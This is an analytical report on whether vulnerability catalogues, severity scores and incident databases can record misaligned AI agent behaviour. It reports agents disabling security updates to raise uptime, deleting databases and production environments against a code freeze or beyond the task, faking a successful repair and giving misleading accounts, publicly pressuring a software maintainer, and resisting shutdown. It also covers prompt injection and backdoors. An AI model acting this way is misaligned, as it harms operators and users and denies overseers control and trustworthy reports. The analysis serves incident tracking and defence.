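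The CVE Program has since turned its attention to AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July. More than 700 people registered, and speakers described duplicate reports, false alarms and overworked maintainers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. Neither the forum nor the pilot deals with how the companies' own models behave. A programme under this much pressure is also unlikely to welcome reports of behaviour that may not happen again.

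### Whether CWE has an entry for a model's own conduct

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably by citing an entry in CWE, MITRE's list of weaknesses. CWE sorts its entries by how abstract they are, from "pillars", the broadest, through "classes" and "bases" to "variants", which usually concern a particular language or technology. A base is specific enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the weakness, but a class often is not.

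Version 4.20, from April 2026, has 944 weaknesses. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* picks out 17 that matter for AI, and 13 of these are general software weaknesses such as missing authorisation checks. The other four are specific to AI:

- failure to handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failure to check the output of generative AI (CWE-1426)
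- prompts built in a way that lets a language model confuse user input with the developer's instructions (CWE-1427)
- model settings that produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs (CWE-1434)

None of them describes a model pursuing the wrong goal. CWE-1426 comes closest. It covers products that use generative AI whose behaviour "cannot be directly controlled" but don't check whether its output fits the intended security policy. The uptime agent's command to turn off updates was an output of this kind, and nothing checked it. The entry doesn't require an attacker either. But it assumes that the model will sometimes misbehave, and places the weakness in the product that failed to catch it.

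CWE-250, a much older entry on running with unnecessary privileges, now lists "Excessive Agency" as another name, which links it to the OWASP entry discussed earlier. An analyst could therefore file the uptime agent under CWE-250 for its permissions and CWE-1426 for the missing check. Both classifications would lead to a useful repair, but a researcher could not learn from them which models tend to game their goals.

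MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* says it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. It also says that CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, whether from design, code, configuration or data. On that view, CWE could in principle include an entry for a model's own conduct. Somebody would have to define the weakness precisely enough for others to recognise it, and research on that is at an early stage.

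### Scoring the uptime agent

A CVE number identifies a flaw without indicating how urgent it is. For that, most security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the analyst has to fill in eight base metrics. Four describe how an attacker gets in:

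| Metric | Subverted uptime agent | Accidental uptime agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker must be | Network: the attacker sends text that ends up in a log the agent reads | No answer, since there is no attacker to locate |
| Attack complexity: obstacles beyond the attacker's control | Low, if the planted text works reliably | No answer, since nobody is attempting anything |
| Privileges required: access the attacker needs beforehand | None | No answer: the agent has high privileges, but nobody had to obtain them |
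| User interaction: whether another person must take part | None | "None" is literally true, but the metric asks about help with an attack |

The other four are scope and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scope is whether the damage spreads beyond the system with the flaw, and each loss is rated none, low or high. Suppose the analyst rates the changed setting as a low loss of integrity, finds no other loss, and treats the agent and server as one system.

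Each answer has a fixed weight. For the subverted agent, the exploitability part of the score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The impact part is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The total is 5.3, which is medium severity.

For the accidental agent, the analyst has to invent some answers because there is no attacker to describe. The analyst could argue that nothing stood in the way of the harm and use the same values as before, which again gives 5.3. The analyst could also treat the agent as a local user with administrator rights. The exploitability part then falls to 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85, or about 0.80, and the total, which CVSS always rounds up, is 2.3, a low severity. The first score is more than double the second, although the agent did the same thing to the same server.

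The operator most needs to know how often the agent will game its goal, but CVSS has no base metric for this. The omission is deliberate, because CVSS measures severity and not likelihood. It is tolerable when the threat is an attacker, since a flaw that is easy to exploit will probably attract one. But ease of access does not indicate how likely an agent is to game its goal.

CVSS also caps scores at 10.0. The worst possible vector in version 3.1 is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H, which means an easy attack over the network, without privileges or help from a user, that affects other systems and causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula gives this vector about 10.7, which is reduced to 10.0. A flaw that lets an attacker ruin one company can reach that score, so a flaw that leads to a nationwide disaster cannot score higher. Organisations can use optional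 environmental metrics to adjust the score for their own circumstances, such as a test machine or a power grid, but the limit still applies.

The 10.0 ceiling does little harm in the job CVSS was made for, because a team should fix a vulnerability with that score at once, and a score of 14 would not make anyone work faster. The ceiling becomes a problem when people use the score to compare the dangers of different AI systems.

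Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems connected with it. It also adds a supplemental safety metric, which records whether people could suffer more than minor injuries. This metric goes beyond data and uptime, but supplemental metrics do not change the score. An organisation assessing its own systems can mark a knock-on loss of integrity or availability as a danger to human safety, which can raise the score. The maximum is still 10, and the analyst still has to describe an attack.

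OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project adjusts a CVSS score for features that make an agent riskier, such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. These features matter for the uptime agent, whose autonomy is a large part of the problem. But scorers must still choose values for the CVSS attacker metrics first, so the choice between 2.3 and 5.3 remains arbitrary.

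Another approach is to learn severity from evidence. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) propose a score that a neural network derives from code, model files and threat intelligence, and they validate it against CVE records and the costs of real incidents. Costs are a promising measure because they have no upper limit and do not depend on anyone's intentions. But the paper defines a vulnerability as a flaw that threat actors can exploit, so its method does not cover accidental rogues either.

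### Why a trained model is hard to patch

GitLab's customers could fix the prompt injection flaw by installing a newer version. A trained model has no faulty line of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The developer can train it further, change its standing instructions or filter its output. Any of these may reduce the unwanted behaviour without removing it, and may change other behaviour.

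It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked, because a model can respond differently to the same task on different runs. Suppose the uptime agent turns off updates in one run out of 50. A tester who runs the unrepaired agent 100 times still has a 13% chance of never seeing this. The tester would need about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and clean runs on one server are weak evidence of how the agent would behave on a different one.

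NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues from such features that models should not normally get CVE numbers. NVIDIA makes AI chips and also publishes models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is serious. CVE numbers exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix. A tendency to memorise training data or be manipulated by adversarial prompts belongs to machine learning in general, so a number for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA compares the model to a database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passed on the attacker's query. It accepts one possible exception, a model with a backdoor that someone planted by poisoning its training data, because people can identify and avoid the specific poisoned file.

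The comparison works less well for misaligned behaviour. A database that runs a malicious query is doing what its makers intended, but nobody intended the uptime agent to leave a server open to attack. If one model games its goals far more often than its rivals do, the difference is specific to that product, and customers could respond by choosing another. The CVE Program tells authorities to assign numbers whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a patch is not a decisive objection.

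The existing CVE rules help when many products use the same model. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number. If the vulnerability comes from using another product's functions, the numbering depends on whether there is a secure way to use them. If there is, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, a single number covers them all. Applied to AI, this rule would turn the dispute between NVIDIA and its critics into a testable question of whether a careful developer can build a safe product on the model.

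The simple uptime agent's misbehaviour can be recorded and scored as a vulnerability, because the developer can withhold permission to change the update settings. The case is much less clear for the agent that has to schedule updates and keeps postponing them, because the fault may lie in the goal that the operator wrote, and a CVE record describes products rather than instructions.

### A separate channel for AI flaws

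If CVE is the wrong place for a model's conduct, AI flaws could have their own reporting system. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and others argued for disclosure of AI flaws by outside researchers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of such a system. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, a definition that clearly covers the uptime agent. This resembles the broader half of the CVE definition, but it adds safety and doesn't mention exploitation.

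Reporters using the system first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Answering "no" to the second question does not disqualify the report, and the reporter simply skips the questions about attackers. The reporter has to fill in only six fields and can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

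In a survey of 12 existing reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and only three allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also need its version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product.

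FLARE-AI is so far an open-source tool with a public demonstration. Its makers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before designing it, and several of those organisations have committed to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they describe AI flaw reporting as decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software. An operator could use FLARE-AI to tell a developer about the uptime agent. But the tool does not store reports centrally, so other operators would learn of the case only if a recipient published it.

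The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source catalogue, has categories for ethics and performance as well as security. One of its reports describes bias in a model that rates text as positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. Nobody had attacked the model, so the entry shows that a catalogue can record a model's own conduct under a stable identifier. But Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's site, and none of the 40 was dated after 2023. By comparison, the CVE list has about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

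## Do incident and risk databases record what the attack catalogues leave out?

Attack catalogues and vulnerability records start from an attacker or a flawed product. Risk databases collect dangers that researchers have described, whether or not they have happened, and incident databases collect cases of actual harm. Entries in either database don't have to involve an attacker, so an AI that goes rogue by accident can appear in both.

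### Three questions about cause

Trend Micro took its distinction between intended and unintended harm from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from published frameworks and sorts them under common headings. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) counted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found that writers often used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

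The repository classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each classification has an "other" option for unclear cases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and an unintentional risk as one due to an unexpected outcome. The table applies these classifications to the three versions of the uptime agent.

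| Question | Malicious | Subverted | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | A human | A human, acting through the operator's AI system | The AI system |
| Was it intended? | Yes | Yes, by the attacker | Arguable |
| When did it arise? | After deployment | After deployment, or before it if the attacker corrupted the training data | After deployment |

The accidental version is arguable because the definition doesn't specify whose goal or whose expectations count. The agent turned off the updates to raise uptime, and uptime rose, so the outcome was expected given the agent's goal, but the operator didn't expect it. Two careful analysts could therefore give opposite answers, and a count of "intentional" incidents could include misaligned agents alongside fraudsters.

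A separate classification sorts risks by type into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Category 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers conflicts with the goals of designers or users. Its examples include reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that suited its training but not the situations it meets later. The uptime agent clearly fits this category, as do the deceptive, power-seeking systems mentioned earlier.

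The repository therefore includes the behaviour that ATLAS does not cover. But an entry shows only that somebody has described a risk, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises separating reported incidents from predicted ones.

### What the AI Incident Database contains

The AI Incident Database is the main source of reported incidents. Members of the public and experts submit reports, many of them news stories, and the Responsible AI Collaborative reviews them. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to sort the incidents under the repository's headings. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

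Most of the incidents that the database adds to the attack catalogues are not cases of misalignment. An earlier breakdown in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents under malicious actors and 22% under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. ATLAS leaves most of these out because they target people rather than AI systems. For 2025 alone, the share involving malicious actors was 57%.

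*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews incidents and identifies six routes to harm. Attacks on AI systems are only one of them. Three of the six are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what CSET calls integration harm.

MIT's written summaries don't include a share for category 7.1, but we can estimate it roughly. The domain of AI failures accounts for 22% of all incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the "overwhelming majority" of these fall under category 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Category 7.1 shares the remainder with four other categories, so it probably accounts for a few per cent of all incidents at most.

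That low figure doesn't show that misaligned behaviour is rare, because 7.1 and 7.3 are hard to tell apart. One analyst could record that the uptime agent pursued the wrong goal, and another that it wasn't capable enough to weigh security against uptime. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that each incident gets a single domain even though many span several.

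The shares also depend on which incidents have been classified. In the AI Incident Database's own set of labels, which is based on the MIT scheme, almost as many incidents fall under AI system failures (261) as under malicious actors (283).

How well a language model sorts the incidents has been tested only on a small scale. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. It did so on every classification only after the researchers revised its instructions, using the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement that low is an easy standard for a model to match, and it makes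 the tracker's severity ratings a poor basis for ranking incidents.

### Searching incidents for attacks

Incident databases can also supply new entries for the attack catalogues. Foundjem and colleagues, whose severity score came up earlier, collected 93 distinct threats to machine learning systems, including 26 from real incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to retrieve passages from more than 300 scientific articles and extract the attackers' methods, the vulnerabilities and the stage of development affected. They also examined 854 software repositories for vulnerable components.

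The threats reported as missing from ATLAS include copying a commercial language model by sending it many queries, extracting data that a model has memorised, and using a model's own preferences between outputs to refine an attack on it. Adding these would help defenders, but they are all attacks or leaks rather than rogue behaviour by the model itself.

Foundjem and colleagues got this result because they looked for tactics, techniques and procedures, the vocabulary of attack matrices. An incident with no attacker therefore had little chance of becoming one of the 93 threats. Only 12 of those threats came from a database of well over a thousand incidents. The study is good evidence only that ATLAS was incomplete as a list of attacks.

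Using a language model to extract techniques adds further uncertainty. A model asked to find an attacker's technique in an article will tend to produce one, even if the article describes something closer to an accident. The researchers required the model to ground its answers in retrieved text, which makes invention less likely but doesn't show what the model missed. They also ran it at a setting that allows some randomness, so a second run might produce a different list. The paper contains at least one technical error. It gives GPT-2, which is a transformer, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. Whoever made the mistake, it's a reason to check individual entries before relying on them.

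### The Loss of Control Observatory

Users often post an AI system's odd behaviour online long before a journalist writes about it, if one ever does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built the Loss of Control Observatory to collect such posts, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports what the observatory found between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as misalignment without concealment.

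They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the text in the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the evidence was clear and that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one.

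| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. None scored 9 and only one scored 8.

The case that scored 8 shows what this method can catch. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that has about 130 million downloads a month. When the volunteer who maintains it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him by name of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. The agent had tried to pressure a person into giving way, but the case would mean very little in a vulnerability catalogue because nobody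 broke into a system, no data leaked and the software kept working.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also rated harm on a scale that avoids the ceiling problem of CVSS. Its top level is for global and irrecoverable harm, and the level below is for severe and persistent harm to large populations. They found no catastrophic cases. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, though in one case a Google coding tool misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs.

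Verification is the method's weak point. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, on the same kind of scale as in the MIT pilot, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. That is a good result, although the researchers chose Opus from nine models because it did best on those same posts. The test shows only that the model scores a post as an expert would, not that the screenshot is real or that the user described the situation honestly. The researchers told the model to mark down promotional posts, jokes and doubtful claims, and they looked into the background of some cases themselves. They did not routinely contact the posters, and they accept that some reports may be fake.

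Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, from 65 to 319. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about AI deception cannot by itself explain the rise. But several new coding agents came out in the same period, and people may have become better at documenting what they saw. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 in the year so far.

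Newspapers call these incidents "loss of control", but in most of them the user could still stop or correct the system. One of the clearer exceptions was an agent that kept deleting emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, used a stricter standard. It reported in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real case to test its methods on. Most of the Observatory's incidents are better described as misaligned behaviour, some of it deceptive.

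### Two deletions without an intruder

The 2025 Replit case, which OWASP's leaders chose to illustrate Rogue Agents, is now a standard example of harm without an attack. The database deleted in that case held records on more than 1,200 executives. It was deleted during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

An analyst could still classify the case under either MIT's category 7.1 or 7.3. The agent ignored the freeze and then gave misleading answers, which looks like a system pursuing its own course and covering it up. But it may have lost track of the instruction and then invented answers, as language models often do. The publicity led Replit to change its agent without first settling which explanation was right.

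The case also shows a problem with the Observatory's count. Its software had merged five posts about Replit into one incident, and the researchers then split them into five because the posts spanned 93 days. But by their description, two of the posts are about the same database deletion and two are about a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase. The fifth is a round-up of several companies' agents. Two events and a round-up were therefore counted as five incidents. This barely affects the total of 698, but the researchers checked by hand only groups of three or more posts, so similar errors may remain among the rest.

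The other case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to press reports repeated by Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues stress that the system was "working as designed". Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify the agent as Kiro, AWS's own coding tool, and note that the full details are not public.

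Amazon disputed this version. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to the AI.

The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own emphasis, since Amazon sells Kiro and the researchers are arguing for monitoring loss of control. If a competent engineer with the same permissions would not have deleted a live environment to fix a routine bug, then the permissions only partly explain what happened.

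Under either account, the operator's first repair is to restrict the permissions, but the incident is recorded differently. Amazon's account makes "human" the answer to MIT's question about who caused the harm, and the case becomes one more access error of a kind that security teams have handled for decades. The other account makes the answer "AI" and places the case in the statistics on misaligned behaviour. A database that allows only one answer per incident leaves out either the permission or the agent's decision. It would be better to record both as separate contributing causes, as accident investigators do.

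### Rates, causes and unreported cases

None of these collections can show how often AI agents misbehave per use, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to trust an agent with a server. Nobody outside the companies knows how much people use agents. If people used them ten times as much in the Observatory's last month as in its first, the rate of incidents per use fell by about half, even though the number of incidents grew 4.9-fold.

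The databases also differ in what they count as one entry. OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor of AI incidents, works from news reports. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the Observatory's figures for July, so more than 300 incidents in the Observatory's collection appear as a single entry in *AIM*.

Causes are just as hard to establish. A transcript shows what an agent did and what it wrote about its reasons, and several of the Observatory's cases rest partly on an agent's confession. One coding agent explained that it had faked a successful repair "so you'd stop being angry". A language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything when a user demands one, so these confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise similar caution about a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect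 the process that produced its actions. They also concede that the most damaging cases, including the AWS outage, may have more to do with limited ability than hidden goals.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, grades the incidents in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by how far the agent went. The lowest of the four tiers is for agents that stay within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers cover agents that subvert routine security or monitoring, and the top tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. This scale partly avoids the question of motive, because an analyst can apply it to a case like Replit's without first deciding why the agent acted as it did.

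Many cases go unreported. Daniel Atherton, who works on the AI Incident Database, told TIME that reporting worldwide covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. According to Atherton (2025), the database added about 100 incidents of all kinds between August and October 2025, some of them old events that had only just come to light. The Observatory found 65 cases of misaligned or deceptive behaviour in the month from mid-October, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database had captured only a small fraction of what they found. Their own search covered one social network, whose users include many programmers. Employees who see an agent misbehave at work are often not free to post about it. The public tends to learn of large incidents inside companies, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, from the companies' own disclosures, if at all. New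 laws in the EU and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

Under-reporting probably matters most for concealed behaviour. The Observatory's cases of deception are all ones that someone detected, so its count would miss an agent that hid its actions well. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or failed to notice.

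## Are existing security frameworks enough for the systems deployed today?

Operators cannot use incident databases to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave. People who think existing security practice is enough reasonably argue that operators do not need this estimate. An agent can harm only what it can reach, and security teams have spent decades deciding what users and programs may reach.

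### The argument from reach

Suppose the operator of the uptime agent doesn't know whether it will game its goal, misread an instruction or obey a planted one. Least privilege stops it from changing the update settings. Isolation confines it and its mistakes to the one server it manages. Logs on a separate machine record what it did, regardless of what it reports. If its actions are reversible, for instance because the operator keeps a copy of the server's configuration, an administrator can restore the old settings in minutes. These controls don't depend on the agent's reasons, so they apply equally to a confused agent, a hijacked one and a scheming one.

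On this view, an AI agent is another insider, and organisations already guard against insiders without having to know their intentions. A bank that requires two signatures on large payments does not need to find out which clerks are honest, and the rule stops a clerk who typed an extra zero as well as a thief.

Most of the harm in the cases described so far also looks familiar, because it was a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. However, the agent that published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer damaged none of the three.

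The main advantage of these safeguards is that they do not need the model's cooperation. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think tank's summary of comments sent to NIST, reports that several companies wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning one that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same request. Two commenting organisations cited attacks that got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. That figure does not show how often models misbehave unprompted, but a fixed rule outside the model helps against both attacks and unprompted misbehaviour.

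### Nothing to add, or something to extend

The argument from reach can support a strong claim or a moderate one. The strong claim is that the frameworks need no additions and organisations only have to apply them. The moderate claim is that the principles hold but the frameworks still need adapting to agents.

Hardly anyone defends the strong claim in writing. Kranz comes closest by denying that rogue AI exists, because frameworks would not need to cover it if it didn't. The moderate claim is close to an industry consensus. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute it to Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the research centre CSET and the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, among others.

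Extending a framework often means writing an overlay, a selection of existing controls adjusted for one kind of system. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan for a set of overlays, including some for single agents and for systems of several agents. They focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of controls, has released companion guides for language models and agents. According to its announcement, *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, security teams can use them "without adopting a new framework". The same announcement lists unbounded agent autonomy among the risks that traditional controls "were never built to address". The guides' publishers therefore take the moderate position,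 though two of the three also sell products for securing agents.

One reply to NIST, *Agent Security RFI*, disputes the comparison with ordinary software. It argues that nobody can fully specify, trace or patch an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour is learned rather than programmed. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, since so much security work consists of finding and patching flaws. It matters less for the moderate claim, because access controls can restrict an agent even when nobody can predict its behaviour.

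### The American request and its replies

In January 2026 the US government asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and concentrated on risks that arise from the AI model inside an agent. It grouped them under three headings:

- attacks through the data a model meets in training or use, such as prompt injection and data poisoning
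- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor
- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives

The last heading covers the accidental version of the uptime agent. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* is more explicit, describing models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST, a US standards body, was therefore treating misaligned behaviour as a security risk fifteen months after Trend Micro complained that the frameworks had no place for it.

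NIST also limited its request for information to agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the agent itself, and it excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The request covered misaligned behaviour only as a threat to the three traditional security goals, so an agent that manipulates a person without touching any data would probably be out of scope. But NIST did not assume that existing practice would be enough. As part of one of its nine priority questions, it asked whether some cybersecurity practices "may not be appropriate" for agents.

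Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) wrote the official summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5). They found widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but "will require adaptation". Commenters therefore largely rejected the strong claim and accepted the moderate one. They also widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is slowing adoption.

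Wallsten and Oh Lam reach much the same conclusion from more than 80 substantive comments. They report that the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks, and that the most recommended safeguards were least privilege, isolation and control of the agent while it runs. Most of the comments they list came from companies and trade associations. Firms that have already built their products and compliance work around NIST's frameworks have good reason to want those frameworks extended, so the agreement is weaker evidence than its breadth suggests.

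The replies also focused on a different danger. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the consensus was that the biggest threat is prompt injection through material the agent reads. Broad agreement that the frameworks can be extended to cover that attack does not show that they can be extended to cover an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. Some respondents did raise this harder case, including the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, which cited research on models that resist being shut down.

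According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the US government's definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, uses the definition in federal law, which covers events that endanger information or a system "without lawful authority" and events that violate the law or a security policy. The uptime agent had authority to change the settings, so its actions probably do not meet the first condition. They could meet the second if the operator had a written rule about updates.

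The classification decides whether anyone reacts, because a company's response plan starts when somebody declares an incident. If the security team concludes that the agent broke no rule, the case goes to whoever maintains the agent, and the other servers it manages may go unchecked. NIST's own staff still had a narrow view of AI's role in incidents in the spring of 2026. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop that May, fits AI into the working definition as the "victim or target" of an incident.

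### Six agencies and one condition

In May 2026, cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published the guidance that supplied the uptime example. It is also the clearest official statement that AI belongs inside ordinary security. The agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats.

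The agencies' claim is weaker than it sounds, because they put a good deal of new advice under existing headings. They list goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour among the risks of agents. Several of their recommendations have no real counterpart for ordinary software, which has no goals that could drift and gives no account of its own behaviour that could be false. They advise developers to test for specification gaming and to build security constraints into the agent's goals alongside performance. They advise operators to compare the goals an agent is pursuing with an approved baseline, and to check what it says it will do against what it does.

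The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also concede a gap. They write that OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS concentrate on the vulnerabilities of such models, so "some attack vectors unique to agentic AI may not be fully captured". This concession covers attacks, not misaligned behaviour, and it leaves out OWASP's newer list for agents, which the agencies include only as further reading. Their paragraph on "rogue agents" is about compromised agents, while the uptime agent appears under behaviour risks.

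The guidance recommends system-theoretic analysis, which looks for dangers in how the parts of a system interact, because checking each part separately is not enough for agents. This too goes beyond what most security teams do today.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say that until practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should value reversibility and containment above efficiency. So the agencies claim, at most, that existing frameworks make agents safe when those agents cannot do much harm.

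### What NIST has published since the summer

US agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since a presidential order of September 2026. In federal documents, the term now covers any AI agent, including ordinary ones.

The most important of the new documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US standards institute NIST published in October 2026 with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed.

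The new definition excludes the subverted version of the uptime agent and probably covers the accidental one, whereas ATLAS covers only the subverted version. In the accidental version, the operator asked for uptime but never asked for the updates to stop, and keeping a server patched is a plausible implicit policy. Whether stopping the updates was "significant" depends on the server, and on an isolated test machine it would hardly count.

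NIST, NSA and CISA also answer the complaint from Anthropic and Microsoft. They define a control incident as one in which an AI system is the source, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but the agencies say that the two kinds "are not coextensive". Their examples of the difference include agents that move physical machinery or make payments without authorisation. The agencies whose frameworks are in question therefore accept that the standard definition of an incident does not cover every control incident.

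Much of the practical advice is nevertheless familiar. It draws on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, with references to individual controls, and starts from least privilege and restricted network access. Other items are new, such as watching for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices also call for a training run, evaluation or deployment to begin only after a structured risk assessment, and only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

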